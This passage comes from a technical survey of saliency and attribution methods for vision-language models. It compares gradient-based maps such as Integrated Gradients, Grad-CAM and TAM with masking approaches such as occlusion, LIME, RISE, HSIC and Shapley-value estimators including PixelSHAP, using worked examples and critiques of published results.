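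This problem is worst at the start of a search. If the search begins with a blank image and reveals one region at a time, perhaps none of the 64 regions is enough on its own to produce a box. All of them then score zero, and the first choice is arbitrary. The collaboration score helps because it starts from the full image. With only one region removed, the model will probably still write a box, and small differences in its position allow the search to compare regions. Averaging repeated calls also helps. If six answers out of ten contain a box with an IoU of 0.8 and four contain none, the average is 0.48, which at least distinguishes this mask from one that never produces a box.

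A model may also return a box when the object is hidden. Asked to locate a kettle covered by a black patch, the model may put a box around the patch, and the IoU could be 0.95. Judging by the necessity score, the kettle's own pixels would then seem to hardly matter. An analyst can check for this by first asking the model whether the masked picture contains a kettle, and counting the box only if the answer is yes.

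## Gradient methods and the two arguments for leaving them

A gradient method calculates how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the target score, such as the probability of "yes" in the kettle question. It does this without covering any part of the image.

### From the answer back to the pixels

The simplest gradient method runs one forward pass to get the target score and one backward pass to get its derivatives. Each pixel has three colour values and so three derivatives, which the analyst combines into one number, for example by taking the largest absolute value. The resulting map is brightest at the pixels where a small change would move the score most.

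A small change can be a poor guide to a large one. Suppose the probability of "yes" depends only on how visible the kettle is, from $v = 0$ (completely blurred) to $v = 1$ (clear):

$$p(v) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(10v - 4)}}$$

At $v = 1$ the probability is 0.998 and the slope of the curve is 0.025. If the slope stayed constant, blurring the kettle completely would lower the probability by only 0.025, but the actual drop is 0.98. The curve is nearly flat at $v = 1$ because the probability is already close to 1. Researchers call this problem saturation.

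Integrated Gradients reduces this problem by collecting derivatives along a path from a baseline image $x_0$ to the real image $x$:

$$\text{IG}(x) = (x - x_0) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(x_0 + \alpha (x - x_0)\big)\, d\alpha$$

Here $f$ is the target score and $\alpha$ is the position along the path. Software approximates the integral with an average over a limited number of steps. *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses 50 steps, which take 50 forward and 50 backward passes. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the exact attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x_0)$, which is 0.98 for the kettle in the example. How the method divides this total among the pixels depends on the path, which runs through faded versions of the photograph that are unlike the model's usual inputs.

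### Reading a layer inside the model

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a layer inside the model, where each image patch has its own vector. *SurgXBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that interpret surgical images, applies it to one output token at a time. It takes the token's logit $z_j$ and computes the derivative with respect to the visual features $A_k$ in the last layer of the language model:

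$$G_k = \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial A_k}$$

Standard Grad-CAM averages these derivatives over the patches to get one weight per feature. For each patch, it then multiplies the features by their weights, adds up the results and sets negative totals to zero. This takes one forward and one backward pass and produces a map with one value per patch.

In a standard language model, the score of an answer token comes from the vector at the position just before it. Attention carries information to that position from the image positions. After the last attention step, the image vectors can no longer affect the score, so its derivative with respect to them is zero. Grad-CAM therefore has to use vectors from before that step, and its map depends on which layer the analyst picks.

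*From Redundancy to Relevance*, by Zhang, Quan and colleagues, introduces LLaVA-CAM, which builds on Smooth Grad-CAM++. Smooth Grad-CAM++ averages its calculation over several noisy copies of the image, and each copy needs its own forward and backward pass. Chen and colleagues describe LLaVA-CAM as applying this smoothing to the probabilities of individual tokens.

### A map without a backward pass

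Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, avoid the backward pass altogether. The last step of a language model multiplies a vector by a set of classifier weights for each token in the vocabulary. Token Activation Map (TAM) applies the weights for the chosen token to the final vectors of the image patches:

$$A_t = \max(0,\; F^v w_t)$$

Each row of $F^v$ is the vector of one patch, and $w_t$ holds the weights for token $t$. A patch gets a high value for "kettle" if the classifier would score "kettle" highly at that patch. TAM needs only the forward passes that produce the answer.

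Li and colleagues say that Grad-CAM gives the same map here, because the gradient is the classifier weight. This is true of a score computed at the image patches, but the model's actual score for "kettle" comes from a text position, and the final image vectors don't affect it. TAM therefore marks patches whose vectors resemble the word, and these may not be the patches that led the model to write it. This supports Chen and colleagues' objection that activation maps lack a direct causal link between input and output.

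TAM is also designed to reduce interference from earlier words. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the ordinary map for "fork" also highlights the plate, because "plate" came earlier in the caption. TAM averages the maps of the prompt tokens and the earlier answer tokens, giving more weight to those most related to the current word. It then scales this average to fit the current word's map as closely as possible and subtracts it from that map.

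Suppose the map for "hob" has values of 6 on the kettle, 8 on the hob and 1 on the wall, while the average map of the earlier words has 8, 2 and 1. The best-fitting scale for the average map is 0.94, and subtracting the scaled map leaves −1.5, 6.1 and 0.1. TAM sets negative values to zero, which removes the kettle from the map, and also filters out isolated specks. But if the model wrote "hob" partly because kettles usually stand on hobs, the correction has removed something that belonged on the map.

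Work on activation maps continues. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) also deals with interference from context, and *Diffusion-CAM* (2026) adapts the approach to multimodal models that generate text by diffusion instead of one token at a time.

### Using gradients to choose a mask

Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, combine gradients with masking. They adapt IGOS++, an earlier method that starts with a rough heatmap and improves it step by step. Let $H$ be a heatmap with values from 0 to 1, $x_H$ the image with only the marked areas visible, and $x_{1-H}$ the image with those areas blurred. In this notation, their objective is:

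$$\min_H \; f(x_{1-H}) - f(x_H) + g(H)$$

The first term is small when blurring the marked areas lowers the score. The second rewards areas that support the answer on their own, and $g(H)$ penalises heatmaps that are large or ragged. EAGLE's search combines the same two quantities, necessity and sufficiency, but tries regions one at a time. IGOS++ uses backward passes to adjust the whole heatmap at once, and each adjustment takes at least two forward and two backward passes.

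To explain a long answer, Xing and colleagues compare each token's log probability on the real image with its log probability on a blurred one. They keep the tokens with the largest drops and add up their log probabilities to get $f$. In one example, the answer from LLaVA-1.5 is that Leonardo da Vinci created a painting. The later pieces of the name, such as "ardo" and "inci", stay likely when the image is blurred because they follow from the earlier ones, so the method leaves them out. It also leaves out the first token of the answer, which often sets the structure of the sentence.

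Even with access to the weights, computing a gradient may require extra engineering. Some models crop the image with ordinary image-processing code that derivatives can't pass through, so Xing and colleagues had to replace it with differentiable operations. Li and colleagues had a similar problem with methods that use attention weights. The fast attention code in common use doesn't return those weights, so they rewrote it.

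| Method | What it needs from inside the model | Passes for one target |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Derivatives at the pixels | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated Gradients | Derivatives at the pixels, at every step | 50 forward and 50 backward with 50 steps |
| Grad-CAM | Patch vectors in one layer and their derivatives | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| LLaVA-CAM | The same, for noisy copies of the image | 1 forward and 1 backward per copy |
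| IGOS++, as adapted by Xing and colleagues | Derivatives with respect to the heatmap | At least 2 forward and 2 backward per adjustment |
| TAM | Final patch vectors and classifier weights | The forward passes that write the answer |

### The argument from access

The argument from access has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Gradient and activation methods need a backward pass or values from inside the model.
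2. A forward interface provides neither.
3. A user therefore can't run these methods through a forward interface.

The first premise holds for every method in the table. Even TAM, which has no backward pass, needs the patch vectors and the classifier weights. The second is true by definition, and the three large providers' services fit that definition. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on models that zoom into large photographs, shows the effect in practice. It compares seven models and draws heatmaps from the reply tokens' attention to the image. Only the five open models have heatmaps, because the proprietary models' attention is unavailable.

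The conclusion applies only to users of closed models. OpenAI and Google can compute gradients for their own models and could return a heatmap with each answer. The argument also gives no reason to think that masking methods produce better explanations than gradient methods do.

It also assumes that a derivative requires a backward pass. A derivative describes how outputs change with inputs, and a user of a forward interface can observe both.

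### Estimating a gradient from model calls

The obvious way to estimate a derivative is to change one input value by a small amount $\varepsilon$ and measure the effect:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + \varepsilon e_i) - f(x)}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $e_i$ picks out the value to change. LLaVA-1.5 takes images of 336 by 336 pixels with three colour values each, or 338,688 values in total. This method needs one call for each value and one for the original image, so a single gradient takes 338,689 calls.

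Using 64 regions instead of individual values reduces the number of calls to 65. The analyst fades each region slightly towards the baseline and measures the change in the score. But fading a region slightly may change the score by less than it varies between identical calls. Suppose that fading one region lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.900 to 0.899, and that the service returns only text. After 180,000 calls on each of the original and faded images, the standard error of the difference would still be as large as the difference.

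The effect of a stronger fade is easier to measure, and the strongest fade covers the region completely. An analyst who uses the strongest fade is removing one region at a time, which is a perturbation method.

Zhang and colleagues change all the pixels at once, using random noise. They make $n$ noisy copies of the image, multiply each copy's noise $z_i$ by its score, and average the results:

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{n\sigma^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x + z_i)\, z_i$$

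The likelihood-ratio estimator adds noise $z$ to the image $x$ and averages the product of the noise and the resulting score, $f(x+z)$. The noise at each pixel is Gaussian, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. If brightening a pixel raises the score, positive noise at that pixel tends to come with higher scores, so the average for that pixel is positive. For weak noise, $f(x+z)$ is approximately $f(x) + \nabla f(x) \cdot z$. Multiplying by $z$ and averaging gives $\sigma^2 \nabla f(x)$, so dividing by $\sigma^2$ recovers the gradient.

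The estimate is right on average, but each pixel's value is very noisy. With $g_i$ for the true derivative at pixel value $i$, Zhang and colleagues' derivation gives a variance of about:

$$\text{Var}(\hat g_i) \approx \frac{1}{n}\left( \frac{f(x)^2}{\sigma^2} + g_i^2 + \sum_k g_k^2 \right)$$

Weaker noise brings the estimate closer to the true gradient on average but makes the first term larger. The last term sums the squared derivatives of the score with respect to every value in the image, because noise in the other values also changes the score. Zhang and colleagues reduce that term by adding noise to only one randomly placed rectangle at a time.

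The estimator was tested on image classifiers, where the true gradient could be computed for comparison. The cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients, where 100% means the same direction and 0% means no relation, was 11.4% with 10,000 noisy copies and 20.5% with 100,000. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing them one at a time would take 150,529 calls and would recover nearly the whole gradient if the model gives exact scores. Restricting the noise to blocks a tenth of the image's size raised the similarity to 38.5%.

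Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 copies and 3-by-3 blocks in their main tests, but they did not state whether they made 1,000 calls in total or 1,000 for each of nine blocks. Integrated Gradients needs a gradient at each of its 50 steps, so it would take at least 50,000 calls with fresh copies at every step.

The resulting maps did slightly better on insertion and deletion than maps from true gradients. Zhang and colleagues credit the smoothing effect of the noise, which is plausible. The accuracy of the gradient estimates can't explain the improvement if they point in such a different direction from the true gradient. The noise also had a variance of 1.0, which makes it about as strong as the image's contrast if the pixel values have the usual scaling. Adding noise that strong tests how the score responds to a heavily damaged image, much as random masking does.

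GPT-Vision returned only text, so explaining its answers required a substitute for the class probability. In classification, the substitute was the distance between the model's category and the target category in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. For open questions, it was a comparison between embeddings of the answer and a reference text, made using an open model. In one example, GPT-Vision misjudged which of two cars was slower, and the explanation map was concentrated on the left-hand car. Outsiders can't compute GPT-Vision's true gradient, so they can't check how close such a map comes to it.

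### The argument from targets

The argument from targets would apply even to someone with the weights. A useful gradient needs a score that changes smoothly with the pixels, and generated text doesn't change smoothly. Suppose the kettle slowly fades and the probability of the word "kettle" falls from 0.90 to 0.51. A model that always writes the likeliest word will write "kettle" throughout, then switch to "pan" once that becomes likelier. The derivative of any score computed from the written word is zero on either side of the switch and undefined at the switch. A bounding box written as text jumps in the same way when an edge moves from 250 to 251.

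But the analyst can often choose a smooth score that is close to what they want to explain.

| What the analyst wants to explain | Differentiable? | A differentiable score to use |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a chosen token or text | Yes | That probability |
| Box that a detector outputs as continuous numbers | Yes | The coordinates, or IoU while the boxes overlap |
| Written answer | No | Probability of that answer |
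| Box written with location tokens | No | Average coordinate, weighted by the tokens' probabilities |
| Whether a mask corrects a wrong answer | No | Probability of the right answer |

These substitutes have limits. When two boxes don't overlap, the gradient of IoU doesn't show how to move them closer together. An average coordinate can also mislead. If a model is equally likely to put an edge at 200 or 800, the average is 500, a position the model would almost never predict.

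An analyst with the weights can also keep the original score and average it over the answers the model might write. Let $r(y)$ be any score for a finished answer $y$, such as the IoU of a parsed box, or 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then:

$$\nabla \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, r(y) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x)$$

The right-hand side contains no derivative of $r$, so the analyst can sample several answers, multiply the gradient of each answer's log probability by that answer's score, and average the results. With few samples the average is noisy, but it estimates a true gradient for a target that seemed unsuitable for gradient methods. Zhang and colleagues' estimator relies on a similar effect, since averaging over noisy images smooths out the jumps in a text answer.

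So when the weights are available, the argument from targets is weaker than it often sounds. It also doesn't apply to the main targets in the recent search papers. Gu and colleagues and EAGLE both use token probabilities, which are differentiable, and Chen and colleagues run LLaVA-CAM and the adapted IGOS++ on the same models for comparison. Gu and colleagues instead avoid gradients because an answer depends on how the image and the text interact, which they say makes gradients through the vision encoder an unreliable guide to causes.

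### Doubts about gradients that access would not settle

Chen and colleagues criticise LLaVA-CAM and attention maps for depending on the choice of layer. The criticism is fair, and a model's architecture can make the choice harder. *ViRA* uses only layers with full attention, so it averages attention over 8 of the 32 layers in Qwen3.5-9B but all 28 in DeepEyesV2. Not all gradient methods have this problem, though. Input gradients and IGOS++ take their derivatives at the image itself, so the analyst doesn't have to pick a layer. Xing and colleagues give a similar reason for working at the image, since several encoders or image resolutions make it hard to match internal features to places in the picture.

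Chen and colleagues call IGOS++ sensitive to its other settings. Xing and colleagues' own tests support this, since increasing one penalty weight from 0.1 to 1.0 worsened the deletion score on MMVP from 0.366 to 0.514.

Long answers also cause problems for gradient methods. According to Chen and colleagues, small disturbances build up over a long sequence, and words predictable from the text obscure the effect of the image. *FastRM* (2024) adds that gradient maps for long outputs take a lot of time and memory. Xing and colleagues respond by explaining only the tokens that depend on the image. Chen and colleagues object that a poor selection of tokens will distort the map, and they say EAGLE avoids this because it doesn't rely on such a selection. But EAGLE's target score can include the same predictable words, so the problem comes mostly from the score rather than the method used to explain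 it.

Neither approach can find much if the answer hardly depends on the image. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their optimisation may fail when the real and blurred images give similar scores. They excluded such cases from their comparisons, leaving 35% of the MMVP questions.

A more basic objection is that sensitivity to a small change isn't the same as reliance. The saturated kettle curve shows that this objection holds for a plain gradient. The objection is weaker against Integrated Gradients, which accounts for the whole change from the baseline, and against IGOS++, which runs the model on masked images and measures the result. Masking can also miss reliance. If a photograph contains two kettles and either is enough for a "yes", covering one at a time will have almost no effect, so both will seem unimportant. Integrated Gradients would usually divide the credit between them. Even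 so, *SurgXBench*, which uses Grad-CAM, says that the maps may show where a model focuses without fully capturing its reasoning, and treats its analysis of LLaVA as a soft measure.

Gu and colleagues also cite the sanity checks for saliency maps by Adebayo and colleagues (2018). These checks test whether a map changes when what it is meant to explain changes. For example, a researcher can replace a model's trained weights with random numbers and compute the map again. If the map still outlines the object in the photograph, it is probably following edges in the image rather than anything the model has learned. Defenders of gradients can reply that each test covers one method on one model, so one method's failure doesn't discredit the rest. The 2018 work also came years before LLaVA, so the newer methods need their own checks.

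Li and colleagues ran a related check on TAM that they call a placebo test, replacing a word's map with the map of a randomly chosen earlier word. The overlap with the object fell to 6.2%, less than a quarter of its usual value. This is good evidence that the maps are specific to the word, but it doesn't test whether they depend on the trained weights.

Li and colleagues also object to masking. They argue that hiding part of an image changes the text the model writes, so the word under study may vanish or appear in a different context, and comparing the model's confidence in it before and after is then meaningless. Forced scoring avoids much of this problem by holding the text fixed, but under a heavy mask it may measure the probability of a sentence the model would never write.

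Because of this objection, they evaluate TAM by how well its maps match people's outlines of the named objects. This measures whether a map looks reasonable to a person, but a map could outline the kettle perfectly even if the model had relied on the hob. Xing and colleagues found that their heatmaps for LLaVA-1.5 had a rank correlation of about −0.2 with maps of where people looked. Either the model uses different parts of the picture from people or the heatmaps are wrong, and comparing them with human judgement can't show which.

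## Scoring regions by random masks and Shapley values

The simplest perturbation methods choose all their masks before the first model call. They may hide each region separately or draw thousands of masks at random. Because no mask depends on an earlier result, the analyst can send all the requests at once and then combine the answers into one score per region. A search method instead uses the results so far to choose what to mask next.

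In the formulas below, $U$ is the set of all $n$ regions and $f(S)$ is the target score when only the regions in $S$ are visible.

### Hiding one region at a time

Occlusion hides each region in turn and records how far the target score falls:

$$a_i = f(U) - f(U \setminus \{i\})$$

This is the necessity score of a single region. Scoring all $n$ regions takes $n+1$ calls, or 65 for an image with 64 regions. Another version slides a window across the image. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) tested a 64×64-pixel window that moved 8 pixels at a time, which gives 441 positions on a 224×224-pixel image.

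Occlusion never hides two separate regions together, so it can miss their joint effect, as in the earlier example of the two kettles. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) gives the example of a face, where hiding an eye and the mouth together may lower the score far more than hiding either alone. The other methods in this family therefore hide many regions at once.

### LIME

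LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple linear model to the results of random masks. For an image it works as follows:

1. Cut the image into superpixels. For each mask, draw at random how many to keep, then which ones.
2. Grey out the rest, call the model and record the target score.
3. Give each mask a weight $\pi(S)$ that shrinks as the masked image gets further from the original.
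4. Pick a small number of regions, such as ten, that best predict the target score, and fit one coefficient $w_i$ to each.

The fit minimises the weighted squared error:

$$\sum_S \pi(S) \Big( f(S) - \sum_{i \in S} w_i \Big)^2$$

A large positive $w_i$ means that the target score tends to be higher when region $i$ is visible. With 64 regions there are 64 possible coefficients, so the fit needs at least 64 masks, and in practice far more. Petsiuk and colleagues used 1,000, the number in LIME's published code.

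A linear model assumes that the effects of regions add up. Suppose an image shows two kettles, and the probability of "yes" rises by 0.6 whether one or both are visible. Coefficients of 0.6 for each kettle would predict a rise of 1.2 for the pair, while lower coefficients that fit the pair would underestimate each kettle alone. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a model is highly non-linear, and suggest reporting how well the linear model matches the results from masked images. They also point out that regions can be the wrong unit, since no superpixel is responsible when a model calls every sepia photograph "retro".

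The coefficients also depend on which masks the analyst draws. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines the sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Running the method again with new masks is an easy way to check how much the coefficients vary, though it doubles the number of calls.

### RISE

RISE replaces the linear fit with an average. It multiplies each mask by the target score it produced, adds up the results and rescales them:

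$$a(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N \, \mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{j=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_j) \, M_j(\lambda)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a pixel, $M_j(\lambda)$ is the value of mask $j$ at that pixel, $N$ is the number of masks and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average mask value. Each mask starts as a 7-by-7 grid of zeros and ones, each equally likely. RISE smoothly enlarges the grid until it is slightly bigger than the image, then crops it at a random position. The smooth enlargement avoids sharp edges, which could themselves affect the model, and the random crop varies where the grid divides the image.

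*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, if we ignore the smoothing, a pixel's score is the average target score over the masks that keep it. An irrelevant pixel therefore scores about the average over all masks rather than zero. If that average is 0.60, a patch of bare wall will score about 0.60 and the kettle perhaps 0.80, so only the differences between pixels matter.

The formula also adds some avoidable noise because it divides by the expected number of masks that keep a pixel, while the actual number varies by chance. With 4,000 masks and a model that always returns 0.90, the scores of the grid cells would still have a standard deviation of about 0.014. Dividing by the actual count would remove this variation.

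Petsiuk and colleagues ran RISE with 4,000 masks on the image classifier VGG16 and 8,000 on ResNet50. On ResNet50, RISE had an insertion score of 0.727, against 0.694 for LIME and 0.662 for the sliding window. But RISE made eight times as many model calls as LIME and about 18 times as many as the sliding window, so the extra calls may explain part of its lead. Even with thousands of masks, some RISE maps had visible background noise.

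Petsiuk and colleagues also applied RISE to image captions by using the probability of the next word as the target score, which is forced scoring. For a photograph captioned "A horse and carriage on a city street", they made separate maps for "horse", "carriage" and "white", a word the caption didn't contain. D-RISE uses the same kind of mask with a score for bounding boxes.

### Measuring dependence instead of an average

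Novello and colleagues keep the random masks but replace the average with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a measure of how strongly two quantities depend on each other. If a region has no effect on the target score, the score is independent of whether a mask kept that region, and the true HSIC is zero.

To estimate it, the method compares every pair of masks. For region $i$, the matrix $K_i$ has a 1 wherever two masks treat the region in the same way (both keep it or both hide it) and a 0 elsewhere. The matrix $L$ has values near 1 wherever two masks led to similar target scores. The region's score is:

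$$h_i = \frac{1}{(N-1)^2} \, \text{tr}(K_i C L C)$$

The matrix $C$ subtracts the row and column averages, and the trace, tr, sums the diagonal of the result. The score is high when masks that both hide or both keep the region also tend to produce similar target scores.

HSIC can detect effects that an average misses. Suppose the target score stays near 0.5 when a region is visible, but is 0.1 half the time and 0.9 the other half when the region is hidden. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so RISE would rate the region as irrelevant, while its HSIC would be well above zero. But HSIC has no sign, so a region that lowers the probability of "yes" can score as high as one that raises it. The analyst needs the average scores to tell them apart.

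With 764 masks on a 7-by-7 grid, HSIC took about 1 second per image on ResNet50, against 8.4 seconds for RISE. Its deletion score was slightly better (0.106 against 0.114), but its insertion score was clearly worse (0.470 against 0.554). Novello and colleagues suggest that insertion favours RISE because its maps are more spread out. They also compared maps each method made from fewer masks with maps made from 13,000. HSIC's maps needed fewer masks to become stable, though a stable map can still be wrong.

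The same masks can show which regions matter only in combination. The interaction between regions $i$ and $j$ is the HSIC of the pair minus the HSIC of each region alone. In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the most important single patch, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. Novello and colleagues chose their examples by hand and say that not every image has significant interactions. The calculation needs no further model calls, and it reveals interactions that a map with one score per region cannot show.

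### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For an image, the players are the regions and the winnings are the difference between the target score on the full image and on the blank one. Imagine revealing the regions one at a time in a random order and crediting each with the change in the target score when it appears. A region's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

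$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq U \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \big[ f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in $S$ come before region $i$.

Suppose a photograph has only three regions: a kettle on the left, another on the right and a hob. The question is again whether the picture contains a kettle, and the (invented) probabilities of "yes" are:

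| Visible regions | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Hob | 0.20 |
| Either kettle, or both | 0.70 |
| Hob and either kettle, or all three | 0.95 |

The kettles are redundant, because the second adds nothing once the first is visible. The three regions can be revealed in six orders. The left kettle adds 0.60 in the two orders where it comes first, 0.75 in the order where it comes right after the hob, and nothing in the three orders where the right kettle comes before it. Its Shapley value is therefore (0.60 + 0.60 + 0.75) / 6 = 0.325, and the right kettle's is the same. The hob adds 0.25 in the four orders where a kettle precedes it and 0.10 in the two where it comes first, an average of 0.20. The three values sum to 0.85, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.95.

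| Region | Occlusion | RISE, using all eight masks | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left kettle | 0 | 0.825 | 0.325 |
| Right kettle | 0 | 0.825 | 0.325 |
| Hob | 0.25 | 0.763 | 0.20 |

Occlusion gives the kettles no credit, so an analyst using it would conclude that the model relies on the hob. RISE and Shapley values give credit to both kettles. But if the analyst uses either method to choose the two regions that best support the answer, the result is the two kettles, which together give a probability of 0.70, while the hob with either kettle gives 0.95.

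Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the main argument for Shapley values. Among explanations that assign each region a number and add these numbers up, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the numbers account for the full score, a missing input gets zero, and a region's number never falls when the model changes so that the region contributes at least as much in every context. The theorem shows how to divide a total fairly among regions, but not which few regions would be enough for the answer. The kettle example shows that these two questions can have different answers.

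The values still depend on the baseline. Lundberg and Lee's definition averages the model's prediction over what the hidden parts might plausibly contain given the visible ones. Covering the hidden parts with a black patch only crudely approximates that average.

### Estimating Shapley values

The Shapley formula uses the target score of every possible set of regions, so an exact calculation for 64 regions needs all $2^{64}$ masks. At a million calls per second, this would take about 585,000 years. With 10 regions it takes 1,024 calls, which is why some methods use a few large regions.

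Permutation sampling averages over a random sample of the orders. Each order of 64 regions passes through 63 partly masked images, and all orders share the blank image and the full one, so 100 orders take 6,302 calls. In the example, the left kettle's credit has a standard deviation of 0.33 between orders, so after 100 orders its estimated value would have a standard error of 0.033, a tenth of the value.

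KernelSHAP gets the same values from a linear fit like LIME's. Lundberg and Lee showed that the coefficients of the fit are exactly the Shapley values if it covers all masks and weights each one by:

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|} \, |S| \, (n-|S|)}$$

LIME's own weights don't produce Shapley values. The weights that do are infinite for the blank and full images, so the fit must match the model's output exactly on both. Among the other masks, those that show or hide very few regions get the most weight. With 64 regions, the 128 masks that show or hide a single region get more than a fifth of this remaining weight.

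In practice, KernelSHAP uses a sample of the masks. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that regression gave much more accurate estimates than averaging over orders. Its tests used decision trees, including one that relied on only 3 of 100 inputs, so they give little evidence of how many calls a multimodal model would need.

Cafagna and colleagues, who explain whole captions by the similarity of their embeddings, choose the masks with the highest weights instead of sampling them at random. This reduced the errors by orders of magnitude, but their smallest budget in that test was an eighth of all possible masks, which for 64 regions would be $2^{61}$. With 2,048 calls, their rule would choose the 128 masks that show only one region or hide only one, then spend the rest on masks that show or hide only two, so no mask would leave about half the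 image visible. They warn that a fixed budget of 2,048 can easily give unreliable maps as the number of regions grows.

They solve this by using about 8 to 12 regions that follow the content of the image. With 11 regions, 2,048 calls cover every possible mask. However, the main version of their method finds these regions from the activations of the model's vision encoder, which a forward interface doesn't provide.

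### PixelSHAP

PixelSHAP gets its regions from separate models instead. Grounding DINO finds the objects in a picture, and SAM traces their outlines (Goldshmidt, 2025, *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*). PixelSHAP hides each object on its own, then hides some random combinations of objects, and collects the vision-language model's answer each time. It estimates a Shapley value for each object from how similar these answers are to the original answer.

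A mask that follows an object's outline exactly leaves a recognisable silhouette, while a rectangular mask removes the outline but can also cover nearby objects. Goldshmidt's compromise, Bounding Box with Overlap Avoidance (BBOA), covers the whole rectangle and then restores any other objects inside it.

To test PixelSHAP, Goldshmidt gave GPT-4o photographs with labelled objects. GPT-4o wrote a question about each photograph and named the object someone would need to look at to answer it. Goldshmidt then used PixelSHAP to explain four models' answers and counted how often the object it ranked highest was the one GPT-4o had named.

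| Explained model or baseline | Top object matches |
|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision | 52.7% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 49.8% |
| Always choosing the most central object | 37.5% |
| Always choosing the largest object | 22.7% |

The figures for the four models use BBOA. For GPT-4o, exact outlines gave 57.6% and plain rectangles 53.2%.

These results show that PixelSHAP often finds the object a question is about. But a match doesn't show that the model used that object, as with the comparison between TAM's maps and people's outlines. Goldshmidt takes the commercial models' higher scores as a sign that these models attend more precisely to what matters. That may be right, but the explanations for these models could also be less noisy.

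The similarity drop comes closer to testing reliance, because it measures how much the answer changes when the top-ranked object is hidden. With BBOA, it ranged from 21.4 to 27.6 across the four models. Always hiding the largest object gave 23.7. PixelSHAP's advantage is much smaller on this measure, although the comparison is a little unfair to PixelSHAP because hiding a large object also removes more of the picture.

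Goldshmidt says that PixelSHAP needs only slightly more model calls than there are objects. If so, nearly all of its calls hide one object at a time, and its scores will be close to those from occlusion. In the kettle example, occlusion gave both kettles a score of zero. Goldshmidt argues that hiding single objects already gives a 92% correlation with exact Shapley values, but that figure comes from TokenSHAP, an earlier method for text prompts. Occlusion and Shapley values are most likely to differ on photographs with several similar objects, which are the cases PixelSHAP is meant to resolve.

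### PixelSHAP on traffic scenes

*Understanding What Vision-Language Models See in Traffic* applies PixelSHAP to the same four models, using 250 driving photographs. Three annotators picked an object at random in each scene and wrote a question that required looking at it, such as which vehicle poses the greatest safety concern. The paper keeps only scenes where the annotators largely agreed.

PixelSHAP's top object matched theirs 63.8% of the time for GPT-4o and 64.7% for Gemini. A version of RISE that hides random sets of whole objects matched 43.1% and 47.6% of the time. For LLaVA the lead was smaller, 48.9% against 41.3%. Choosing the largest object matched theirs 38.4% of the time. Accuracy fell in scenes with more than 15 objects, and errors in the objects' outlines lowered it by 8 to 15%.

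The submission gives two incompatible figures for the number of calls required. In one passage, a scene with 10 to 15 objects typically takes 100 to 300 calls. In another, the number of calls is two to three times the number of objects, which would be 20 to 45 for the same scene. The difference matters for interpreting the results, because 20 calls can test far fewer combinations of objects than 300.

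A second test, on everyday photographs, also has a discrepancy. The submission says human annotators prepared the questions, but its PixelSHAP scores are identical to Goldshmidt's, whose questions came from GPT-4o. Until someone explains this, the results on everyday photographs shouldn't count as independent support for the driving results.

### How much comes from the image at all

MM-SHAP, a method by Parcalabescu and Frank, uses Shapley values to measure how much a model relies overall on the image and how much on the text. It treats image patches and words as players in the same game, adds up the absolute Shapley values for each modality and reports each total as a share of the whole. In the driving submission's example, a model might rely 60% on vision and 40% on text.

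A low image share would be a useful warning that a model may be answering from the wording of the question. But a high share doesn't show which pedestrian the model reacted to, or whether it used the right part of the scene. Taking absolute values also stops estimation errors from cancelling out. If 60 irrelevant patches each have an estimated value of plus or minus 0.01, they add 0.60 to the image's total even though their true contribution is zero.

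### What random masks do well

Since the masks do not depend on earlier results, the calls can run in parallel, and waiting time depends mainly on how many the service accepts at once. If each call takes two seconds and the service handles 100 in parallel, 8,000 calls take under three minutes. The analyst can also keep the text answers and score them again with a different similarity measure, without new calls.

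Random masks are also efficient when the answers are noisy. Suppose a service returns only "yes" or "no" and the analyst can make 1,600 calls. Occlusion could test each of 64 regions about 25 times, which gives a standard error of 0.10 when the probability of "yes" is near 0.5. If random masks keep each region half the time, each is visible in about 800 calls and hidden in the rest. The difference between the two proportions of "yes" then has a standard error of at most about 0.025 for every region. Each call helps estimate the effects of all 64 regions, so there's no need to repeat the same mask.

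Ribeiro and colleagues' definition of LIME explicitly allows a target that is either 0 or 1, so this approach works with text-only access. But it measures a region's average effect across heavily masked images, which may be smaller or larger than the effect of hiding that region in the full photograph.

### Redundant regions and small sets

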